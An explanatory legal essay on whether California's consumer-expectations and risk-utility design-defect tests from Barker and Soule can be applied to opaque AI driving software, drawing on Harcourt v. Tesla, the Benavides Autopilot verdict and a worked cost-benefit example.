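# Barker v. Lull and Soule v. General Motors: which design-defect test fits opaque AI and autonomous vehicles

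## What did Barker and Soule decide?

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California held that an injured person can prove a product's design defective under either of two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, which California courts call the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its benefits do not outweigh its risks. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), the court kept both tests but limited the consumer-expectations test to failures that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Both cases concerned mechanical products, a construction loader in *Barker* and a 1982 Camaro in *Soule*. Courts and legal scholars now apply the same tests to automated cars and to AI systems whose behaviour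 neither users nor makers can fully explain.

The tests belong to strict products liability, the rule that a maker or seller must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody was careless. Before that rule, an injured person had to prove negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) or breach of warranty (a broken promise about the goods). Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California argued for this simpler rule in 1944, in a separate opinion in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. The court unanimously adopted it in 1963, in Traynor's opinion in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a case about a man hit by a piece of wood that flew out of a combination power tool. In *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson Corp* (1972), the court said the rule was meant to free injured people from the problems of proof in negligence and warranty claims.

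*Greenman* left the word "defect" almost undefined. That hardly matters for a manufacturing defect, where one unit differs from what its maker intended, because comparing it with the plans or with other units will usually reveal the flaw. A design defect is in the plan itself, so every unit has it. The jury can't identify it through those comparisons and needs some other test.

The American Law Institute is a private body whose Restatements summarise the common law and influence courts without binding them. In 1965, its Second Restatement called for strict liability for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, and an official comment linked that phrase to dangers beyond those an ordinary consumer would expect. California's judges rejected the phrase in *Cronin* in 1972, and on the same day they decided a second case, about a danger that any user could see.

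In *Cronin*, a bread van went into a ditch and a porous metal hasp behind the driver's seat snapped. The loaded trays shot forward and threw the driver through the windscreen. The seller wanted the jury to decide whether the flaw had made the van unreasonably dangerous as well as defective. The court rejected this extra element because it "rings of negligence" and because jurors might treat it as something to be proved separately from the defect. The other case, the Supreme Court of California's *Luque v. McLean* (1972), concerned a power mower whose blade passed an unguarded hole a hundred times a second. Celestino Luque slipped on wet grass and his hand went into the hole. The hole was obvious, and the trial judge had told the jury that Luque must prove he was unaware of the defect. The court reversed the resulting defence verdict. It reasoned that a rule limited to hidden defects would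 protect makers who callously ignored obvious dangers and punish those who innocently sold products with concealed ones.

### The loader in Barker

In August 1970, Ray Barker was working on a building site at the University of California at Santa Cruz when the regular operator of a high-lift loader called in sick. The operator later testified to having known that the machine was unsuited to the lifts planned for that day. Barker took over with only limited instruction. The loader weighed about 17,000 pounds and could raise loads to 32 feet, and the ground beneath it sloped sharply in several directions. As Barker lifted a load of lumber towards the second storey, co-workers thought they saw the load tip and shouted to him to jump. He did, and a falling piece of lumber struck him as he scrambled away.

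At trial, Barker's experts faulted the loader for its narrow base and its lack of outriggers, the arms that brace a machine against the ground. They also criticised the missing roll bar and seat belts, the exposed levelling lever and the transmission, which had no "park" position. The defence experts disputed each point. They said that outriggers would have turned the loader into a crane, which was the right machine for such terrain anyway, and that seat belts would have slowed an operator's escape. They blamed the accident on Barker's inexperience. The judge told the jurors that they could hold the defendants liable for the design only if they found the product "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and they found for the defendants by ten votes to two.

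On appeal the defendants made a respectable argument for that instruction. They said that "unreasonably dangerous" added a second hurdle in *Cronin*, which concerned a flawed piece of metal, but adds nothing in a design case, where "defect" simply means unreasonable danger. The Supreme Court of California allowed that this might be correct in theory but still reversed. Its deeper objection was that the Restatement's phrase shielded any product that was no more dangerous than people expected. A maker could even argue that a bad design met expectations because every other unit, familiar to consumers, was just as bad. In a footnote, the court said the Restatement treated expectations as a "ceiling" on the maker's responsibility when they should be a "floor". A product that falls below them is defective, but one that meets them may be too, as Luque's mower could be. The words "intended use" were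 also a mistake, because a maker may not intend a novice to operate the machine even when that is entirely foreseeable.

The two tests follow from this. The consumer-expectations test has its roots in warranty: by putting a product on the market, a maker implies that it will do its job safely. The court added that a plaintiff (the injured person who sues) will often be able to satisfy this test with circumstantial evidence, even when the accident makes it impossible to identify the specific defect. The risk-utility test covers the many cases in which consumers have no idea how safe a product could be. There the jury asks, with hindsight, whether the design embodies "excessive preventable danger". The court listed five factors that jurors may weigh, without closing the list:

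1. the gravity of the danger that the design poses;
2. the likelihood that the danger will materialise;
3. the mechanical feasibility of a safer alternative design;
4. the financial cost of the improved design;
5. the drawbacks of the alternative, for the product and for the consumer.

The fifth factor keeps the test from focusing only on whether a design change would have prevented one particular accident. For example, moving a fuel tank away from the rear bumper might have prevented the explosion in the case but created a greater risk in more common collisions.

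*Kim v. Toyota Motor Corporation* (2018) shows the kind of evidence that such weighing involves. William Kim lost control of a 2005 Toyota pickup on a mountain road and argued that electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to help the driver keep control, should have been standard equipment. An expert put the added cost at $300 to $350 per truck. Toyota replied that no manufacturer then fitted the system as standard on pickups, and the jury found for Toyota. The Supreme Court of California upheld the verdict. It explained that following industry custom is not a defence in itself, but that jurors may consider custom where it bears on the feasibility and cost of an alternative.

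*Barker* also changed who must do the proving. Under the risk-utility test the plaintiff has only to show that the design caused the injury. The burden of proof then passes to the maker, who must persuade the jury that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks and who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The Supreme Court of California gave two reasons for this. Evidence about the feasibility and cost of alternatives is technical and lies mostly in the maker's hands, and a plaintiff who had to assemble it would be back with the burdens of a negligence suit, which strict liability was supposed to lift. (The first reason presupposes a maker who understands its own product, which is less certain with opaque software.)

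Sixteen years later, in *Soule*, General Motors objected that the burden shift forced manufacturers to prove that no safer design existed, which meant proving a negative. An industry group added that modern discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents before trial, gave plaintiffs access to manufacturers' files. The Supreme Court of California rejected both arguments. It reasoned that a manufacturer has to show only that its design's benefits outweighed its dangers, not that the design was the safest possible, and that access to documents does not remove the technical imbalance between a manufacturer and a consumer.

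Under Barker and Soule, a company can take every reasonable precaution and still lose, because the jury judges the product rather than the company's conduct. The company is still not liable for every accident involving its product.

### From the grab bar to the Camaro

The consumer-expectations test appeals to plaintiffs because they can win under it without arguing over engineering trade-offs. The Supreme Court of California's *Campbell v. General Motors Corp* (1982) showed how little evidence they can need. Florence Campbell, aged 62, was riding a San Francisco city bus in a single seat that, unlike the seats behind it, had no grab bar in front. The driver took a corner sharply while gaining speed. Campbell reached out with both arms, found nothing to hold and landed on the floor on the far side of the bus. To prove liability, she offered testimony and photographs but no expert, and the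 trial judge dismissed her case before the defence had presented any evidence.

The supreme court unanimously reversed. Bus travel is a matter of common experience, so jurors who know how Campbell was using the bus, how she was injured and what the seat looked like can apply their own sense of what passengers expect. The standard is what a hypothetical reasonable consumer would expect, so Campbell's personal expectations did not count. Her evidence was also enough for the risk-utility test, because a jury could infer that a bar within reach would have prevented the fall. General Motors should then have had to justify the design.

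*Campbell* left some doubt about whether the consumer-expectations test applied to products outside common experience, and the lower courts disagreed. One found it hard to imagine what an ordinary consumer would expect of a commercial cotton picker. Another approved the test for a dockboard, a spring-loaded plate that bridges the gap between a loading dock and a truck. The dockboard had flown apart hours after a forklift hit it. The court thought some accidents are so bizarre that a juror who had never seen a dockboard might reasonably conclude: "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that."

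Terri Soule's case brought the disagreement to the Supreme Court of California. In January 1984, a Datsun skidded into the path of her Camaro and struck it near the left front wheel. Estimates of the combined speed ranged from 30 to 70 miles per hour. The bracket that held the wheel assembly to the frame tore loose, the wheel collapsed backwards, and the floor beneath the pedals crumpled upwards. Soule broke both ankles, one so badly that a surgeon later fused the joint.

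She blamed a weak weld, which would be a manufacturing defect, and the layout of the bracket and frame, which did nothing to limit how far back the wheel could move once the bracket failed. Her experts testified that the Ford Mustang of the same period had a safer layout. General Motors' experts replied that the Mustang's layout was not distinctly safer across all collisions, and that the crash alone had broken Soule's ankles because she was apparently unbelted and had braced her legs. Specialists in metallurgy, biomechanics, orthopaedics, design engineering and crash simulation all testified. The judge read the jury the standard instruction, which offered both of *Barker*'s tests as alternatives. The jury found a defect, without specifying which, and awarded $1.65 million.

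The supreme court held that the judge should not have offered the jury the consumer-expectations test. Soule's theory depended on how obscure components behaved in an oblique collision whose speed and angle the parties disputed. Ordinary drivers cannot expect a car's frame and suspension to survive every accident intact, and they do not know from experience how a wheel bracket should behave in a collision like Soule's.

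Soule still kept her award because the court found the error harmless. In California, an error in instructing a civil jury overturns a verdict only if the losing side would probably have done better without it. Both sides had tried the case as an engineering dispute. Soule's lawyer mentioned the consumer-expectations test only briefly, none of her witnesses testified that the Camaro had violated anyone's expectations, and the jurors asked no questions suggesting that they had skipped weighing risks and benefits. The court held that the judge had also erred by refusing to explain that a defect is not a cause of injury if the crash would have done the same damage anyway, but it found that error harmless too. Justice Armand Arabian dissented on that point alone and would have reversed.

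### The rule in Soule

Besides a finding of error, General Motors wanted the Supreme Court of California to abolish the consumer-expectations test, which it called a vague standard that rested on the opinions of people who know little about complex products. Failing that, it wanted the test excluded from any case involving a complex product, a car's performance in a crash or technical questions of causation. The court declined to abolish the test or to exclude it from all such cases. It said product injuries vary too much for such a clear line. The question in each case is whether the circumstances of the failure permit an inference that the design performed below the "legitimate, commonly accepted minimum safety assumptions of its ordinary consumers". If the evidence cannot support that inference, the judge must instruct the jury on the risk-utility test alone.

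The court therefore looks at the failure, and the complexity of the machine does not settle the question. Summaries of *Soule* often omit this. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) describes California's standard as one "determined by complexity", which is looser than what the court wrote. In its third footnote, the court explained that ordinary users of a modern car, though it is a complicated product, do expect that it will not explode while idling at a stoplight, lose its steering or brakes on leaving the dealership, or roll over and catch fire in a collision at two miles per hour. Given proof that a car's design caused one of these results, a jury could find the car defective at once, but it would have no such common knowledge to draw on for the Camaro's bracket.

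Where minimum safety is a matter of common knowledge, experts may not tell jurors what an ordinary consumer would or should expect, because jurors must judge that themselves. The manufacturer also may not answer a consumer-expectations claim with expert evidence that the design's benefits justified its risks. The plaintiff in Soule had proposed a test based on the expectations of a consumer whom experts had first informed about reasonable levels of safety. The court replied in footnote 4 that the risk-utility test already serves that purpose better.

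A plaintiff can still use experts under the consumer-expectations test. In footnote 6 of Soule, the court explains that ordinary expectations remain relevant even if it takes an expert to prove that the product was faulty when sold or that its condition caused the injury. Under footnote 4, if only a limited group uses a product and jurors do not share that group's experience, an expert may be able to testify about what its actual users expect.

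*CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (Judicial Council of California, 2025) gives trial judges standard wording for instructing jurors on the consumer-expectations test, and directions on when to use it. The judge first decides whether ordinary consumers can form reasonable minimum safety expectations about the product in the circumstances of its failure. If they cannot, the judge does not instruct the jury on the test. If the evidence could support either answer, the jurors decide whether the test applies and, if it does, whether the product fell short. A plaintiff's statement that the injury came as a surprise is not enough.

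The council's notes also collect appellate rulings since 1994 that develop the rule. One confirms that a product's inherent complexity does not by itself determine which test applies, and another treats anyone whose injury was reasonably foreseeable as a user of the product. A jury can consider both tests as alternatives, and a maker that succeeds under one can still be liable under the other. Plaintiffs elsewhere often have more to prove. Clune counts sixteen jurisdictions that combine the risk-utility test with a requirement that the plaintiff prove a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer design that the maker could have used. The American Law Institute adopted the same requirement in its Third Restatement of 1998, which dropped the consumer-expectations test for design defects.

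## Can people have safety expectations of a car that drives itself?

People can know what a system should do without knowing how it works. Few passengers in a driverless car could explain how its software turns camera images into steering, but that alone does not rule out the consumer-expectations test. Most drivers could not explain how an ordinary car works either, and *Soule* still allows the test when a car explodes at a stoplight.

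Suppose a driverless car, which nobody on board has to supervise, hits a truck parked in plain view on a clear afternoon. Anyone who has driven a car or crossed a street knows that a car should not do that, even if its engineers can't say why it did. Now suppose the same car, in fog, has to choose between a swerving cyclist and a stalled van, and chooses badly. An experienced human driver might not know what to do there, and to judge the choice, jurors would need to know what the sensors could detect, how fast the car could stop and what else it could have done. The software is equally opaque in both cases, but jurors lack a standard of their own only in the second, as they did for the Camaro's wheel bracket. On this reading, *Soule* would let a jury apply the consumer-expectations test to the crash into the parked truck and would require the risk-utility test for the choice in fog.

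Legal scholars have reached different answers, partly because they tend to ask about automated cars in general. In an early article, *Sue My Car Not Me* (2013), Jeffrey Gurney classified drivers by how able they were to intervene and argued that manufacturers should be liable for crashes in autonomous mode. K.C. Webb is among those who think that users have no settled expectations of such cars, which would leave courts with the risk-utility test. Peck predicts a return to the consumer-expectations test. Clayton Masterman and W. Kip Viscusi propose a "specific" version of that test, tied to particular expectations that consumers hold about a product's safety, while Clune defends the test more broadly. Webb's objection is persuasive for the fog but much less so for the parked truck. A test tied to specific expectations could handle both cases, if people do expect a driverless car to stop for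 a stationary truck.

### The toddler in the Model X

The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) shows how strictly judges can apply *Soule*. A two-and-a-half-year-old boy drove the car, and the case did not involve automated driving.

In December 2018 Mallory Harcourt, who was eight and a half months pregnant, bought a Tesla Model X. Four days later she parked it in her driveway and went to change her son's nappy, leaving two doors open and the key fob inside. The boy climbed in. According to the car's data logs, he pressed the brake pedal, moved the gear stalk to drive and then pressed the accelerator. The car hit Harcourt at six or seven miles per hour and pinned her against a wall, breaking her leg and pelvis. Her daughter was born unharmed about a week later.

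The Model X had no start button. With the fob inside, a driver needed only the brake pedal and the gear stalk to get it ready to move. It also had safety features that most cars lacked. An optional setting required the driver to enter a four-digit PIN before setting off, and another feature slowed the car when it sensed an obstacle. Harcourt didn't know about either. The obstacle feature activated during the accident, but no one had set up the PIN.

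Harcourt first sued on six grounds, including negligence and breach of warranty. By trial she had reduced the case to strict liability under the consumer-expectations test alone, and the judge accepted her "abandonment and waiver" of the risk-utility test. The judge asked which feature of the car had performed less safely than people expect. Her side replied that the missing start button was a risk-utility point, and that ordinary consumers expect a two-year-old to be unable to start a car and drive it. The judge dismissed the case after Harcourt presented her evidence, remarking that the Model X might well be defective but that she had chosen a theory that did not fit.

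The California Court of Appeal agreed. It said the Supreme Court of California had recognised minimum safety assumptions in two circumstances: when a product lacks a common safety device in a common situation, as in *Campbell*, and when it fails in an extreme way, like the exploding car in *Soule*. Harcourt's accident fitted neither. It involved misuse, "and an unusual one at that", and her lawyer conceded that the test would not have applied if a young teenager had started the car. The court also doubted that any assumptions people might have about how safe ordinary cars should be around toddlers extended to the Model X, which Harcourt had called "not a normal car".

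Harcourt's best argument was that Americans reasonably expect two-year-olds to be unable to operate cars. The court said this "may be true" but held that it was not enough. Almost every injury from a product is unexpected. If surprise were enough, the consumer expectations test would always apply, and every product that hurt someone would have a design defect.

The court did not publish the opinion at first, so lawyers could not cite it. It published the opinion in April 2026 after requests from the industry group Product Liability Advisory Council and the law firm Horvitz & Levy, according to *The consumer expectations test does not apply to a toddler's operation* (Axelrad, 2026) on the firm's website.

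The court made its remark about "not a normal car" when discussing a toddler's misuse, and it doubted that people had assumptions about such misuse of any car. Makers of driverless cars will probably quote the remark. Read broadly, it would mean that buyers may expect less of a product the more novel it is. But letting a driverless car drive itself is not misuse, and hitting a parked truck in daylight looks much more like the extreme failures in *Soule*.

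Another part of *Harcourt* may cause plaintiffs more trouble. The trial judge wanted an identifiable feature that fell short, and the appeal court also faulted Harcourt for not naming one. Someone hurt by opaque driving software may have only the car's behaviour to point to. That plaintiff would need to show an extreme failure, because the court said jurors may infer a violation in such cases from "the mere fact of malfunction or failure". Plaintiffs would also be unwise to drop the risk-utility test, as Harcourt did. The court found her decision "somewhat surprising", and it left her with no alternative when the consumer-expectations test failed.

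### How airbags became familiar

What counts as unfamiliar changes over time, and airbag cases summarised by the California Court of Appeal show courts disagreeing about when the change has happened. In *Bresnahan v. Chrysler Corp* (1995), where an airbag had deployed in a low-impact collision, the court applied the consumer-expectations test because airbags were by then a "commonplace product". In *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp* (1999), another court refused to apply the test to a low-impact collision. In *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co* (2002), where the airbag had failed to deploy in a high-impact collision, the court applied the test.

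*Bresnahan* and *Pruitt* are hard to reconcile, partly because people can own a device for years without seeing it work. Few drivers know from experience how hard a bump should set off an airbag. *McCabe* is easier, since everyone knows what an airbag is for in a serious crash. Rulings on other car parts divide similarly. Courts have applied the test to a driver's seat that collapsed backwards in a collision, but not to tyre tread separation or to the performance of a roof in a rollover.

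Driverless cars could follow the same path. Someone who rides in them every week will learn how they ordinarily behave at junctions and around parked vehicles, but will learn little about how they behave in emergencies, which are rare. As people become familiar with the cars, the consumer-expectations test may therefore cover more failures without ever covering all of them.

### Autopilot on Card Sound Road

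The best-known trial over car automation so far took place under Florida law and concerned Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with automatic steering. It is Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of automation, which the industry uses, so the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for the car.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely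 injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake.

Before trial, Tesla argued that the plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore could not name any other vehicle that would have warned or braked in those conditions. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected the argument in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (June 2025). She relied on *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corp* (2015), an asbestos case in which Florida's supreme court refused to require a reasonable alternative design for strict liability. The plaintiffs could succeed by showing that a reasonable consumer in McGee's position would have expected the car to sound a warning or brake in time.

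The plaintiffs also did not have to explain exactly what had gone wrong inside the car. Their other expert, Mary Cummings, could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently. The plaintiffs called the relationship between the systems "opaque" because complex algorithms ran them. Judge Bloom still sent the design claim to a jury because the experts had adequately supported three alleged defects: drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, it did too little to keep them attentive, and it neither warned nor braked for obstacles it had detected. But these plaintiffs needed experts, unlike Campbell with her photographs of the bus. The judge noted that Florida law requires expert testimony to prove a design defect.

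On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 33 per cent of the blame to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The jurors valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla owed him $23.1 million. It owed Benavides Leon's estate $19.5 million, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The remaining $200 million of the award was punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss.

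The verdict does not show that the jurors found a breach of consumer expectations. Florida's standard instruction, in Justia's *In Re: Standard Jury Instructions in Civil Cases*, lets a judge put the consumer-expectations test, the risk-utility test or both to the jury. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) challenged the design verdict under both tests and separately challenged a claim that its warnings were inadequate. The case is better evidence that a consumer-expectations claim about driving software can reach a jury without an alternative design, as Judge Bloom ruled in June 2025.

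In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the judge wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) describes another brief opposing the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August.

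### What could a buyer expect in 2019?

Tesla argued after the trial that no ordinary consumer would expect a car to do "something that no other car in existence could do". By its count, manufacturers sold more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, and only one, the Cadillac CT6, restricted the system to certain roads. Only four cars used cameras to check that the driver was paying attention. Emergency braking systems reacted to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and Tesla said none could have prevented a crash like McGee's. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes the same argument in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) and adds that the public knew drivers had to supervise such systems.

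These figures describe what the industry offered, but they are weaker evidence of what buyers expected, since few people shopping for a car in 2019 would have known that emergency braking did not respond to vehicles parked side-on. The court in *Barker* was also wary of excusing a bad design because it was common. Tesla has more support in Florida, where a statute requires jurors to consider the state of the art when the product was made.

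The accelerator gives Tesla a stronger argument. Every driver knows that pressing the pedal makes a car go, and many would be alarmed if the car overrode the pedal. The two sides disputed whether McGee's foot had disabled the automatic braking, but they agreed that about a minute before the crash the car had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

Knowing how a system works can change what it seems reasonable to expect of it, as Tesla's account of the detected obstacles shows. A juror who hears that the car had identified the Tahoe will naturally think that it should have stopped. Tesla replied that the detection came from a "shadow mode", which gathered data for developing future features and could neither steer nor brake. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle the matter for Tesla, because the test concerns the ordinary buyer, who would know nothing about shadow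 mode.

McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but he also thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. His beliefs don't decide the question, which is about what a reasonable consumer would expect, but they suggest how unclear expectations become when a person and a machine share the driving. A fully driverless car would remove some of that uncertainty because the car alone would be doing the braking.

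### Names and advertising

People may form expectations of a new technology from its name and sales pitch before they have any experience of it. The record before the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida contained plenty of such material. A Tesla commercial stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the car's radar would detect anything dense, even "an alien spaceship", and start braking. He added that this probably worked better with Autopilot on than off. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, later concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and noted that other manufacturers generally preferred words such as "assist".

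The owner's manual, by contrast, restricted the automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, with "a fully attentive driver". Yet Tesla let drivers switch the system on elsewhere, including on Card Sound Road. A buyer who found that it worked there might reasonably have thought it was suitable for that road.

The marketing's effect on what people believed is less clear. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers, or about 7 per cent, thought that the car could drive itself. That is a worrying number of drivers, though most of those surveyed did not make this mistake. Cummings acknowledged having no scientific study showing that the name confused users. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he did not think that Musk's claims had affected his purchase, though he had probably watched videos of people driving Teslas hands-free.

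These gaps matter less under the consumer-expectations test than in a misrepresentation claim, where the plaintiff usually has to show that someone relied on a false statement. If advertising has shaped what ordinary buyers expect, a particular driver need not have seen it. Tesla objected that Musk's statements were about future cars and drew the jury's attention away from what was possible in 2019. That objection is fair for some of the statements, such as his 2017 prediction that owners would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years, but not for his 2016 remarks about radar, which described the braking system "in the car".

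### Whose expectations count for a bystander?

Benavides Leon and Angulo had not bought the Tesla, read its manual or accepted its warnings. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that theirs was the first such case with a third-party victim. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury did not blame Tesla.

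Bystanders can sue in Florida, where the standard instruction covers a product that is unreasonably dangerous to "a person in the vicinity", and in California, which counts foreseeable victims as users. But the right to sue does not settle whose expectations set the standard. The Florida instruction measures safety by what "an ordinary consumer" would expect, and Judge Bloom wrote of a reasonable consumer in McGee's position. On that approach, a bystander's claim is judged by the driver's expectations.

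Judging a car by its driver's expectations can help or hurt a bystander. Boastful advertising raises those expectations, which helps a bystander hit by the car. A blunt dashboard warning could lower the standard for that same bystander, who never saw the warning and could not tell whether Autopilot was on. Pedestrians have simpler expectations of their own, that a car should stop at a stop sign and not hit people standing beside the road, whether a person or software is driving. Jurors know these expectations from their own experience and would not need to understand the software to apply them. The risk-utility test avoids the difficulty because the dangers jurors weigh include harm to people outside the car.

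## Can risks and benefits be weighed when nobody can explain the failure?

Jurors can largely weigh risks and benefits without an explanation of the failure. They can compare what two designs do without knowing why, much as a doctor can compare two drugs by how patients fare. A trained driving system learned to drive from a vast number of examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Nobody may be able to say why it steered left, but the cars that run it leave a record of miles, crashes and injuries. Opacity is a bigger problem when jurors have to decide whether a proposed fix would have prevented the plaintiff's crash, and what else the fix would have changed.

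### Barker's five factors and a trained system

The gravity of the danger is the easiest factor to measure. Crash reports record whether people were killed, injured or unhurt, and nobody has to understand the software to count them. Data from a small fleet can still understate the danger, because the worst crashes are rare and may not have happened yet.

Likelihood is harder to estimate than it looks, because fleet data give the number of crashes per mile, while a plaintiff usually complains of a narrower failure. Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility*, imagine a car that hits a cyclist because of the sun and sky behind the cyclist. A similar failure may have killed Joshua Brown, a Tesla driver who was using Autopilot in 2016. According to Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, the leading theory is that the software mistook a white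 trailer for the sky. To estimate how often that failure will recur, engineers must decide which other events count as the same failure: white trailers, all pale objects, or anything in front of a bright sky. They can't work this out from the crash rate alone, but they can get a rough answer by changing the trailer's colour or the light in a simulation and watching when the car brakes. These tests show the conditions in which the system fails, which is often enough for this factor, even if the internal cause remains unknown.

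Engineers can show that a safer alternative is feasible by building one. For a trained system, that often means adding examples and training it again. If the new version stops for the trailer in repeated tests and drives as well as before elsewhere, it is feasible, even if nobody can explain what changed inside. Opacity mainly slows the search for a safer version, because engineers have to guess which examples will help.

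The cost of a fix comes from the maker's accounts. An extra sensor adds to the price of every car, while software is expensive to develop but, as Robertson notes, almost free to distribute. A fair estimate should include the cost of finding and testing the fix.

Opacity matters most when weighing the drawbacks of an alternative design. An engineer who moves a fuel tank can usually work out which collisions will become more dangerous. But retraining can change how a car behaves in situations unrelated to the original failure, and a car that brakes more readily for pale objects may also brake when nothing is there. Over nine months in 2021 and 2022, Tesla owners sent the federal road safety regulator 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Tesla also recalled an update to its "Full Self-Driving" software because it set off the emergency brakes by mistake. Makers can test for such side effects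 before release, but rare ones may take millions of miles of driving to appear.

### What counts as an alternative design?

A plaintiff can propose a different algorithm for braking or steering, which for a trained system means a retrained model. Robertson also lists changes that don't depend on the model's reasoning. A plaintiff might argue that a car with only cameras should have had radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Or the maker could have stopped drivers from using the system on unsuitable roads, as the *Benavides* plaintiffs argued. These alternatives are attractive when the software is opaque, because jurors can understand that a system blocked from operating on a country road won't cause a crash there, even if nobody can explain why the software failed.

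Driver monitoring is another possibility for cars that need supervision. *Consumer Reports* found that some systems kept working with the driver-facing camera covered, while others shut off. Tesla's system checked for pressure on the steering wheel, and a company sold a weight called the "Autopilot Buddy" that imitated a hand. The law generally expects makers to allow for foreseeable misuse, and the open sale of a product designed for that misuse is good evidence that they could foresee it.

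If the maker issues a software fix after the crash, the plaintiff may want to present it as the design the car should have had. Robertson warns that later improvements alone cannot establish a design defect, and technology changes so fast that a plaintiff may struggle to prove the fix was available when the maker designed the car. But Robertson also suggests treating the software as a product in its own right. A court would then look beyond the day the car left the factory. A five-year-old car running last month's software would have to meet last month's standards, so a maker could not defend outdated software by pointing to the car's age.

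This seems right for a maker that can update its cars remotely overnight. It works best when the maker already had the fix, or had enough reports of the problem to look for one. A fix that engineers thought of only because of the plaintiff's crash shows that a safer design was possible, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have supplied it in time.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, human drivers cause 200 injuries per 100 million miles and an automated fleet causes 80. A plaintiff injured by one of the automated cars points to a software patch. Over the same distance, the patch would prevent ten injuries, cause three through needless braking, and cost $2 million. Each injury is valued at $1 million.

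Two correct calculations point to opposite verdicts, depending on what jurors compare the fleet with. The fleet causes 60 per cent fewer injuries than human drivers do, so by that comparison the benefits of the design plainly outweigh its risks. But the patch costs $2 million and would prevent a net seven injuries, worth $7 million. If jurors compare the fleet with a patched version of itself, the maker gave up a net gain of $5 million.

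The maker can reply that *Soule* does not require the safest possible design. That helps, but three of *Barker*'s five factors concern an alternative design, and human drivers are not an alternative design for software. The seven injuries also fit the California Supreme Court's phrase "excessive preventable danger" fairly well. If the plaintiff has a credible patch, the maker will probably have to explain why the car lacked it.

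f the plaintiff has a credible patch, the maker will probably have to explain why the car did not have it.

Now suppose nobody knows how much needless braking the patch would cause. The plaintiff's expert estimates three injuries and the maker's expert estimates 12. Each extra injury takes $1 million off the value of the patch, so it breaks even at eight and loses $4 million at 12. Some jurors may think the true figure is as likely to be below eight as above it. If they decide the case by comparing the design with the patched version, the evidence is evenly balanced and the party with the burden of proof loses. Under *Barker* that party is the maker, but in states that require proof of a reasonable alternative design, such as South Carolina, it is the plaintiff. In *Branham v. Ford Motor Co.* (2010), South Carolina's supreme court required plaintiffs to identify a design flaw and show how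 their alternative would have cured it.

Opaque systems are likely to produce more of these ties because side effects are hard to predict, so the burden of proof will decide more cases. The court put that burden on the maker partly because the maker knows its own product. The maker of a trained system may not know why a car swerved, but it still has the driving logs, the training data and the means to rerun the crash with different software. It also decides how much testing to do before release. A plaintiff has none of this, so the court's reason still applies, though less strongly.

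Even after the shift, the plaintiff must still prove causation. The patch would prevent only ten of the fleet's 80 injuries, so on those figures alone, the chance that it would have prevented this one is one in eight. If the plaintiff has to link the injury to the missing patch, as Campbell linked her fall to the missing grab bar, those odds are not enough, and the plaintiff needs evidence about this particular crash. The best evidence may be a rerun of the logged data through the patched software, which only the maker can readily provide.

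### Who pays for the experts?

*Machines Without Principals* (Vladeck, 2014) shows how expensive weighing risks and benefits can be for a plaintiff who bears the burden of proof. It takes a 1957 Louisiana case in which a Mrs Arnold hurried into the street in front of a car, and replaces the driver with a computer. Suppose driverless cars generally need 15 feet to avoid a collision and the sensors detect her at 12. Under the Third Restatement's test, Arnold would need an engineer to show that a car could avoid a collision within 12 feet, and probably an economist to show that the accidents avoided would justify the cost. The maker's experts would then contest both points.

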